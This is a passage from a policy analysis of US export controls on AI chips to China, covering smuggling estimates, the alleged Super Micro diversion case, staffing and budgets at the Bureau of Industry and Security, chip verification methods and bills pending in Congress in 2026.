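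Chatham House's wider claim, that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, is weaker. It rests largely on Huawei's 2023 phone and DeepSeek's efficient model, and DeepSeek's model relied a good deal on chips that American companies had sold legally. The institute's proposal to spread the controls over several layers deserves more attention. The layers would cover the computing power needed to train a powerful model, the scale on which people can query one, and the identity of customers who rent chips through the cloud. Evading all of these at once would be harder than smuggling a server. Allies would also have to agree to each layer, or buyers would go to whichever country had left it out.

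Unpredictable policy also hurts the advocates of chip sales, who want other countries to build on American technology. Chatham House advises middle powers to be careful about relying on systems they do not control, and links the growth of national AI projects to American behaviour. Washington blocked the H20 in April and released it in July, which gives other governments reason to keep a second supplier.

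Defenders of the bargaining can rightly say that a control the United States will never relax gives China no reason to offer anything. But bargaining works only if both sides know what the control is for and what would end it. Neither the H20's release nor the Affiliates Rule's suspension came with such terms. From 10 January 2027, exporters will have to know who owns half of each of their Chinese customers, unless the two governments postpone the requirement again.

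## 2025 to 2026: smuggling and the capacity to enforce

A ban on selling chips to China works only if chips sold to other countries stay out of China. Nobody counts the chips smuggled in, so every figure for smuggling is an estimate built from indictments, journalism or customs records. The estimate Feith gave the Senate, a median of about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power.

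### How Epoch AI made its estimate

Epoch separately estimated the flow of smuggled chips out of legitimate supply chains and the flow to buyers in China. It ran the calculation many times with different values for the unknown quantities.

To estimate smuggling from the export end, Epoch collected twelve public allegations from 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It assumed that investigators and journalists detect between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling, with a middle value of 25 per cent. At that middle value, the true total would be four times what they found, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch then reduced the estimate because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China, which left a median of about 530,000.

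To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handled. It assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, which is consistent with newspaper investigations that had found 70 to 100. It put each seller's volume at 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch then added a margin for buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a broker.

| Method | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
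|---|---|---|
| Allegations of diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Sales by Chinese brokers | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The detection rate is the most important input to the export-side estimate and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch chose its middle value partly by analogy with the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Lowering the assumed rate from 80 per cent to 10 per cent multiplies the estimate by eight, and Epoch concedes that it cannot tell from the evidence which rate is closer to the truth.

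Two cases also account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. One involves Super Micro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres. No court had ruled on either case when Epoch wrote.

The combined range is probably too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces uncertainty if their errors are independent, but both of these rely partly on the same press reports, so a mistake in the reports would push both estimates the same way. The low end of the combined range is higher than the low end of either method alone because of the averaging, not because of new evidence.

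Earlier estimates roughly agree with Epoch's, but the estimates are not independent of one another. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Using this and other evidence, CNAS estimated that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk based its figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch borrowed much of its model of the brokers from CNAS.

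The claim that smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power also depends on an uncertain estimate of the country's total. Epoch's figures imply that China had legally bought or domestically made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the estimated 660,000 smuggled brings the total to nearly 1.9 million, with smuggled chips making up 35 per cent. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts the total at 2.5 to 2.8 million, which would reduce the smuggled share to about a quarter, though the two totals may not refer to the same date.

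Epoch's finding that smuggling grew is better supported than its estimate of the amount. Epoch estimates that smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, mostly because smugglers switched to Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips. The Financial Times found that Blackwells were the most sought-after chips on the Chinese grey market in mid-2025, and the Super Micro indictment describes large shipments in the same months.

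### What customs records add

Customs records can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. China does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States restricts, so importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. A data note in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

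SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, gives a much larger figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. This figure measures the electricity the chips draw. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.1 million H100s. If many of the chips are Blackwells, which do more work per watt, the number of H100-equivalents would be higher. That is near the top of Epoch's range, but SemiAnalysis also counts chips that arrived in 2026.

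The firm's public evidence starts with a mismatch between Taiwanese and Chinese trade records. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China therefore appears in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. The customs category also covers ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, so Nanos and colleagues looked at prices. The average price in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade was $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs and about right for one full of AI chips. They put the total at $11 billion or more for 2026.

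The price evidence is good, but the mismatch alone is weak evidence of smuggling because legal trade through a third country produces the same pattern, and licensed H200s, also made in Taiwan, may add to it. SemiAnalysis sells subscribers the detailed data behind the 1.5-gigawatt figure and advertises it repeatedly in the article, so the firm gains from an alarming number that outsiders cannot check. Its $11 billion figure can still be compared with Epoch's work. Epoch counts $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers as 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, $11 billion would buy about 620,000, nearly as many in one year as Epoch's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025.

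### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder, director and senior vice-president of Super Micro Computer, a large Californian server maker. The others were Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters reported that prosecutors identified the company only as a "U.S. manufacturer". Super Micro said that it was not a defendant and had cooperated. Gerut (2026) reported in Fortune that the company had previously broken export-control rules in a case involving Iran.

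The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. The defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as if for its own use, with false documents to support the claim. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer. A shipping firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

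The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought. The indictment does not include an exact value for what reached China, but prosecutors allege that the company had no room to store or use so many servers and sent most of them on. Epoch therefore assumed that between half and all of that amount was diverted.

To deceive Super Micro's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers. For a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker set out some of the same dummies and used a hair dryer to remove and reattach serial-number labels, which surveillance cameras recorded. All of this remains an allegation. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

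The same month, the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial* described a smaller scheme in which three people allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips to ship through Thailand.

Reformers can point out that the United States had already banned these sales to China completely, so a stricter ban would not have stopped a buyer who lied about the destination. They can also argue that inspectors who check stickers need better tools, such as chips that report their location. But the Diffusion Rule gives hawks a good answer. It would have let a Southeast Asian company buy only about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence or trusted status, and this one allegedly bought the equivalent of tens of thousands. The $510 million of shipments took place in the last weeks before companies had to comply with the rule. Under it, BIS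 would have had a licence application to examine, though it would still have needed someone to check for forged papers.

Feith complained to the Senate in June 2026 that, even after the indictment, Commerce had apparently added no one new to the Entity List for smuggling in Southeast Asia. Feith also cited a Reuters report that two Chinese universities with close ties to the military, both already on the list, had acquired Super Micro servers.

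### The overseas-subsidiary gap

Some Chinese companies may not have needed smugglers to get advanced chips. Since 17 November 2023, BIS had required a licence to send these chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the company took delivery. In January 2025 the Biden administration folded that requirement into the Diffusion Rule's worldwide system. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it did not make clear whether the older requirement still applied. A lawyer could read the announcement as ending enforcement of that requirement too, which would let Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries buy Blackwell servers freely, as Feith told the Senate.

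BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026. Its guidance confirmed that the 2023 requirement covered subsidiaries of companies based in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau "regardless of where those entities are physically located", as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) puts it. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified rules in force since 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* explains that the requirement remained in force after the May 2025 announcement.

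If BIS is right, anyone who supplied such a subsidiary without a licence in the meantime broke the law. But BIS would have trouble punishing a seller who had relied on BIS's own announcement, especially since liability depends partly on what the exporter knew. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises exporters, says the rollback created an ambiguity. A year of that ambiguity does little to protect honest companies, and it also gives dishonest ones a defence.

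The number of advanced chips that Chinese companies acquired through subsidiaries outside China is unknown. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* reports a claim of hundreds of thousands, while NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the number is unclear. Chips that stayed in Malaysia would not appear in Epoch's smuggling estimate, which covers only hardware that physically entered China. Their owners would not need to move them, since engineers in China could use them over a network.

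McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Feith warned that the guidance might leave another gap, because the non-enforcement announcement may also have weakened the checks that TSMC must make on orders for AI chips. If so, a Chinese company could design its own AI chips and have TSMC make them, as Huawei had done through shell companies. BIS had not said whether it was enforcing those checks.

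Both camps can use this episode, but it supports the reformers' case more. Hawks can say that the administration dropped a broad restriction without replacing it. But BIS took more than a year to write the short statement of existing law that closed the gap, even though this required no new restriction, inspector or appropriation.

### Staff, licences and software at BIS

Congress roughly doubled BIS's funding between 2013 and 2024, and the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2025). But 60 per cent of the new money came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS spent it mainly on the controls that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and on a new office for the security of American technology supply chains. The China chip controls added a third large task in the same two years.

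The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that BIS had no long-term plan for the number of staff and the skills it needed. BIS assessed its needs each year as part of its budget request. It had last made an agency-wide staffing plan in 2016, six years before it began regulating chips by their performance. The auditors recommended a long-term plan and three measures to improve how BIS shares information with the Defense, Energy and State Departments, which review licence applications with it. Commerce agreed with all four recommendations in 2025, but that December it told the auditors it did not plan to respond to them any further.

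By then the agency was shrinking. A Bloomberg investigation from the spring of 2026, published in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, drew on more than 20 people familiar with BIS, as well as staff profiles and federal personnel data. It found that:

- BIS had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19 per cent, which implies that it went from about 530 people to about 430.
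- Nearly a fifth of the 218 people in Export Administration, the unit that writes rules and decides licences, had left. At least 15 licensing officers had gone, and so had the director in charge of chip licences.
- Ten of the unit's twelve most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025, some of them more than once.
- The office that worked with allied governments on export controls was completely empty.

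The last of these creates the most difficulty for anyone who wants allied agreement before further restrictions, because BIS no longer had an office responsible for seeking that agreement.

Licensing slowed at the same time. The Semiconductor Industry Association found that its members waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to export to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, compared with an average of 38 days for all BIS licences in fiscal 2023. These figures cover different groups of applications, so the wait for a given licence may not have doubled. BIS also processed about 25 per cent fewer licences in 2025 than in 2024. A person familiar with the agency's operations blamed a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 per cent fall in applications. The fall in applications explains only part of the drop, because BIS also processed about 12 per cent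 fewer licences per application received. The shutdown came in the autumn, so it cannot explain delays in the first half of the year.

Several people told Bloomberg that the cause was BIS's leadership. Early in 2025 BIS temporarily suspended licensing, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, then insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. His predecessors had rarely looked at individual applications, of which BIS handles more than a hundred a day. The person familiar with operations denied that closer supervision had caused a backlog and said many of those who left were disgruntled employees unwilling to change. A White House spokesman said the days of "rubberstamping" were over. Both sides' accounts of internal meetings come from anonymous sources, but the headcount comes from federal statistics.

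Hawks may not mind slower licensing, but they want BIS to tighten and update its technical rules, which the same staff write. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg that the cuts made BIS less able to draft and revise controls and to foresee their side effects. People familiar with the matter said career staff had warned Kessler that the Affiliates Rule would be hard to carry out, though the person familiar with operations disputed this.

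The evidence on BIS's software dates from soon after the October 2022 rule, when CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* found that analysts searched for smugglers mainly with Google and Microsoft Excel. The government databases they used crashed routinely. Former officials said that the Russian or Chinese military could set up a shell company in days, while BIS might take years to expose one. CSIS thought that $25 million a year for five years would pay for software that could, for example, detect that a supposed tractor manufacturer shared a phone number with a supplier of military engines. CSIS expected the software to make analysts five to ten times as productive. They would then identify more suspects than agents could visit, so CSIS added $19.6 million a year for 48 enforcement staff and secure offices.

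These conditions date from 2022, and BIS may have improved its tools since. But in 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that licence information was still spread across several classified and unclassified systems, and that the other agencies that review applications could not readily access it.

### Reform before money

Congress has not always supported the obvious remedy, a larger enforcement budget. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Raimondo was asking for more enforcement money. Representative Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded with a report on BIS and said the agency had to reform before Congress gave it more money.

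McCaul objected that BIS put business ahead of security. If so, more staff would only have processed more approvals. According to a summary of the report by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, nearly 98 per cent of the 2020 exports to China of items on the Commerce Department's control list went without a licence, and BIS almost never refused a licence when it required one. These figures show how permissive the rules were two years before the chip controls, but they are little evidence of whether BIS enforced them badly.

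The report's recommendations do not fit either camp. McCaul wanted BIS to refuse all exports to China of items controlled for national security, to extend each Entity List entry to the company's whole network, and to treat a presumption of denial as a denial in practice. Those are hawkish positions, but the report also recommended a new inspection agreement with China and allied agreements that would bind each member to the same rules. It called for a lower standard of proof in criminal cases, because prosecutors must show that a violation was wilful, which is hard when a company can plead confusion. It also proposed letting BIS charge licence fees to fund enforcement.

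McCaul therefore put institutional reform first, as reformers do, but his reasons were hawkish and he withheld the money that most reformers think reform requires. Some of the proposals could proceed without new money, including the rule on company networks, which BIS adopted in 2025 as the Affiliates Rule and then suspended. Others could not, such as a new inspection agreement with China, which is of little use without inspectors to send. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* pointed out in 2024 that BIS had just under $200 million a year to cover all dual-use products and all restricted countries. Journalists had meanwhile found at least eight chip-smuggling networks that had each handled deals worth more than $100 million, so two such deals could exceed the agency's annual budget.

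### What Congress has paid for

In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had designated as emergency money for BIS, which was 10.5 per cent of the bureau's total budget. Senators of both parties objected, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. A few months later the administration asked for an increase of more than half in the bureau's budget.

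| Fiscal year | Requested for BIS | Provided by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | not compared here | $191 million, of which the White House withheld $20 million |
| 2026 | $303 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | No final decision; House committee $450 million, Senate committee $414.2 million |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for 830 positions and for funding to more than double its enforcement officers abroad in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Senate appropriators initially offered only $211 million, as Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025) reported. President Trump signed the final appropriation on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The appropriation gave BIS 23 per cent more than in 2025 but $68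 million less than the agency had requested.

BIS's 2027 budget request is nearly double its 2026 budget. In July 2026, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that their unit should be "orders of magnitude larger" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The request would raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669. It would also increase the number of BIS officers stationed abroad from 25 to 65.

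Enforcement would receive $179 million of the $215 million increase. Export Administration would get $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, who would mainly support enforcement cases, and about $20 million for investigations that lead to tariffs. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found no mention of the licence backlog or of better guidance for exporters. This balance is odd because the agency had just taken a year to explain one of its own rules, and an agent can investigate a shipment to a Malaysian subsidiary only if the agency has said clearly that the shipment needs a licence.

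At a hearing covered in Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. He has put the return at three to ten times their cost. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. But the largest settlements that Kessler listed were with Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch, established companies that have money to pay and a reason to settle, while a shell company in Southeast Asia has neither. If BIS judges its agents by the fines they bring in, they will have a reason to prefer cases against established companies to cases against shell companies.

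By late 2026 Congress had shown that it was willing to provide the money but had not yet done so. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* includes the full $450 million for BIS, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* includes $414.2 million. The Senate text was still a committee draft on 12 November. The fiscal year had begun on 1 October without a final budget, and the government was funded until 11 December by a stopgap law, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would amend. Such laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending.

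Money would not solve the problem quickly. The request is for 1,077 positions, but BIS had about 430 people in the spring of 2026 and hoped to add 100 by July. Filling every position would take about 650 recruits, and new agents need training before they can run a case.

Outside groups have mostly supported the increase. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, was among those urging Congress to fund it in full. On licensing, senators of both parties proposed a bill in June 2026 that would set up technical advisory committees (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*).

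### Enforce the existing rules, or write simpler ones?

Reformers cite the smuggling figures and the state of BIS to argue that the government should carry out existing rules before adding more. Chung makes this argument most directly, and adds that allowing some sales to China raises the need for monitoring, because officials then have to tell permitted buyers from forbidden ones. Chung also wants BIS to make better use of its Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose legitimacy it cannot confirm. At present, an exporter can usually satisfy the list's requirements by collecting a signed statement from the customer, which a front company will readily provide. Intelligence analysts could instead keep updating the list with companies that have hidden ties to the Chinese state. They could also work out how they would evade a planned control and tell BIS before it publishes the rule.

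The model for this is the U.S. Treasury, which built its own staff after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to find terrorist money instead of waiting for violations to surface. The precedent is encouraging, but banks already kept records of who sent money to whom, whereas chips change hands with far less paperwork.

Hawks, by contrast, argue that if BIS has too few people to judge each buyer, it should use rules that do not require it to. This was part of the reasoning behind the October 2022 controls. Earlier controls applied mainly when a seller knew that the goods were for a military purpose, and BIS concluded that China's policy of military-civil fusion had made this too hard to establish. CSIS cites a study of 24 Chinese military contracts for AI systems, in which nearly all the identifiable chips were American designs. The buyers had probably used academic or commercial fronts, which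 officials do not have to identify if a ban covers the whole country.

The hawks are right about licensing, because someone has to check each condition for selling the H200, while a flat refusal requires no checking. The export control agency made its own work harder by taking on such a system after losing a fifth of its licensing staff. McCaul's demand that a presumption of denial mean denial and Feith's proposal that Congress write the limits into law have the same advantage as a flat refusal.

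The argument is weaker on smuggling, because a ban reduces licensing work but gives investigators more to do. When the U.S. government blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, Chinese buyers lost their main legal source of Nvidia chips. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips over the next three months, and Epoch treats the block as one cause of the rise in smuggling that year. Some of those chips would have reached China anyway, and China may still have ended up with less computing power than if H20 sales had continued, but the enforcement burden grew.

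Extending the ban to more countries shifts the problem elsewhere. A worldwide licence requirement would have made the buyer in the Super Micro case apply to BIS, along with thousands of honest buyers, when the agency was already taking 76 days to process licences for Canada and Japan. The Diffusion Rule avoided some of this work by exempting close allies and small orders, but this left the shell-company loophole open.

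CSIS's *From Reaction to Strategy* suggests a way to reduce the judgement required without widening the ban. It compares pursuing individual smugglers to "whack-a-mole", because smugglers can replace front companies faster than BIS can list them. Under its proposal, BIS would approve sellers and shipping firms in advance, and the shippers would have to report any shipment that did not arrive on time. Officials could then focus on missing shipments. This would have helped little against a buyer that accepted delivery and then repacked the servers, as the company in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

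The same commentary recommends that BIS focus its limited staff where smuggling is hardest, which again means prioritizing chipmaking machines over chips. Nvidia shipped more than a million leading chips in 2023, worth about $40,000 each, and a single freight box can hold 609 of them, worth about $24 million in total. ASML sold 53 extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that year. Moving each one takes 13 truck-sized containers, so a small agency can realistically track them all.

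## 2025 to 2026: ways to verify and the bills in Congress

BIS could not check millions of chips with its own officers, so reformers want others, including hired auditors, cloud companies and chipmakers, to do much of the checking. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) identifies ten methods that could be in use within about a year, seven of which are most relevant here.

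| Method | Readiness | Resistance to evasion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | In use | High | Expensive, and the site can be staged |
| Location check by signal delay | Prototype | High | Blind until the chip is installed and online |
| Recall of randomly chosen chips | New | High | Swapped labels and replicas |
| Video inspection | Needs adapting | Medium | Faked video |
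| Closer checks on buyers | In use | Medium | Hidden owners |
| Audits of rented computing power | New | Medium | Customers can split their use among providers |
| Tracing of shipping documents | Needs adapting | Low | Forgery |

The two researchers based the ratings on their judgement, not on tests. A "high" rating is supposed to mean that even a well-funded buyer with state backing would find the method difficult to evade. That rating looks generous for inspections, because the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly set up dummy servers for one. It may be generous for location checks too, since Avellar and Grunewald list several ways to defeat them.

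### Locating a chip by signal delay

Each advanced AI chip holds a unique cryptographic key with which it can prove its identity over a network. In a location check, a trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

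maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds is therefore within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay.

Whether a 10-millisecond reply rules out China depends on where the server is. The nearest part of China to Singapore is the island of Hainan, almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip that answers a Singapore server in that time cannot be in China. But the southern tip of China's Yunnan province is only about 820 kilometres from Bangkok, so a chip there could answer a Bangkok server in 10 milliseconds. To rule out China, the reply to Bangkok would have to arrive in about 8 milliseconds.

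A slow reply rules out few locations. A chip in Malaysia with a poor connection might take 40 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, which is consistent with any place within 4,000 kilometres, including Shanghai. Officials could treat a slow reply as a reason to investigate, but it would not be evidence of smuggling.

A smuggler can easily delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. To make a chip in China seem closer, a smuggler could use private fibre lines and faster links, or take over a landmark server and falsify its timings. The speed of light limits how much faster links can help. Even in a vacuum, where light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a signal could cover only 1,500 kilometres each way in 10 milliseconds, which is not enough to reach Hainan from Singapore. This limit would not stop a smuggler who controlled a server, or one who stole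 a key and answered from a machine near the server. The system's security therefore depends heavily on how well the operators protect the keys and the servers.

A location check also can't locate a chip while it is in a box. It might have exposed the alleged Super Micro scheme when the chips failed to report from the buyer's data centre, but chips can also fail to report for legitimate reasons. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that some data centres are cut off from the internet for security, and that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. BIS would need a registry of where each chip should be, a deadline for the chip to report, and someone to visit the site if it didn't.

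Finding the missing chips would be even harder. A location check can warn officials that chips have gone missing, but it does little to recover them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments might enforce international AI agreements, reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

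The cost is small for a company of Nvidia's size. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the basic software built into the chip, would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSIS gives the same figures and assumes 100 to 500 servers worldwide.

The method already works in a rudimentary form on the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version. That version will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips and time replies to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia offers it as part of its software for managing data centres. Honest customers may find it useful, but the software is opt-in, so smugglers can leave it off.

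Nvidia also has a reason to be wary of what such software might show. A chipmaker is generally not liable for what a reseller does with its chips unless it knew the reseller meant to divert them. If its servers had received signals from restricted chips in China, the company would find it much harder to claim it didn't know. BIS guidance already warns exporters against "self-blinding", or deliberately avoiding information about their customers, but doesn't require them to collect location data.

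In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called required tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the tracking bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own product are better evidence than a private remark, and they make "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" is fairer, because nobody has yet run such a system on a large scale against people trying to cheat it.

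### Inspectors, hired auditors and recalled chips

BIS carries out about 1,500 checks a year on foreign users of all the goods it controls, and has one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australasia. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that importers of certain goods hire private auditors to carry out more of these checks. BIS would accredit the audit firms, approve their inspection plans and penalise any firm that failed to follow its plan. It could make an audit a condition of a licence, or waive the licence requirement for buyers that hired an auditor.

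Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided auditors visited larger sites more often. If auditors make 420 visits in six months and choose sites in proportion to the number of chips each should hold, a site with 7,000 of the million chips has about a 95 per cent chance of a visit, but a site with 1,000 has only a 34 per cent chance. The plan would therefore work well against a buyer on the scale alleged in the Super Micro case, but less well against a network of small shell companies.

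The audits would cost an estimated $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' purchase price. That is about $3,000 a visit, which seems low for an overseas inspection, but even at ten times that rate the audits would cost only 0.05 per cent of the purchase price. BIS can't do the inspections itself, because two million chips would require 1,680 visits a year, more than it now makes for every kind of product combined. Grunewald thinks BIS could run the programme with 6 to 14 staff, though he is very uncertain about that figure.

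An auditor paid by the importer has a reason to be lenient. BIS could withdraw the auditor's accreditation, but only after discovering the leniency, probably by repeating some of the inspections. Under the proposal, BIS would need fewer inspectors, but it would still need people who can judge the quality of an inspection.

The Super Micro indictment describes how an inspection can fail. Besides the dummy servers and moved labels, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone present against a list sent in advance, look for tampered labels and make sure the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch on a sample of chips and have each one prove its identity with its key, which a dummy cannot do.

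BIS could also recall chips by choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby U.S. embassy or commercial office. A chip already in China would be hard to return that quickly. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one studied group of 1,056, so a few recalls would not cause much disruption. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica, and BIS would need the same registry that location checks require. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

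### Checking who rents the chips

Location checks and inspections can confirm that a chip is in Singapore, but they can't show whether an American university or a Chinese military contractor is using it. That information comes from the cloud provider, which knows who pays the bill and how much computing power each customer uses.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty ways of monitoring and controlling AI computing by how ready they are for use. Providers' billing records are ready now, because companies already keep them for commercial reasons. Checks on customers' identities need more work, mainly so that providers can share information. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy, but they have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Meters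 built into the chip to count its calculations would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread, so waiting for them before adding restrictions would delay those restrictions into the 2030s.

An auditor can estimate a customer's total computing work from ordinary records:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of that speed used × seconds

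A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and uses 40 per cent of their peak speed performs about 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of the 10²⁵ above which the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models. If a limit were set at 10²⁵, the customer could reach it by renting 1,000 chips from each of ten providers for the same 30 days, and no provider would see more than a tenth of the total. Splitting a training run this way would be slow and awkward, which is some protection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud.

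### Four bills

Congress considered several of these methods in 2026, along with new restrictions. Three of the four main bills went into the annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of that bill on 8 December.

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 | Restriction or capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal diversion | In the negotiated defence bill | Mainly capacity |
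| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control use of chips over a network | Passed the House 369 to 22 in January; Senate version not passed | Legal capacity for later restrictions |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress a role in licensing | In the negotiated defence bill | Mainly restriction |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment, backed by American controls | In the negotiated defence bill | Both, but mainly restriction |

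Attaching the bills to the defence package matters because Congress passes one every year. A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, failed by the same route in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, led lobbying that got it removed (The Business Times, 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*). This time Senator Scott, the chairman of the Banking Committee, approved the three bills just before the hearing on 3 December. The House was expected to vote within days of the text's release, but none of the measures had yet become law. Beijing had already denounced them as a threat to global supply chains in July, when they first moved towards the package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).
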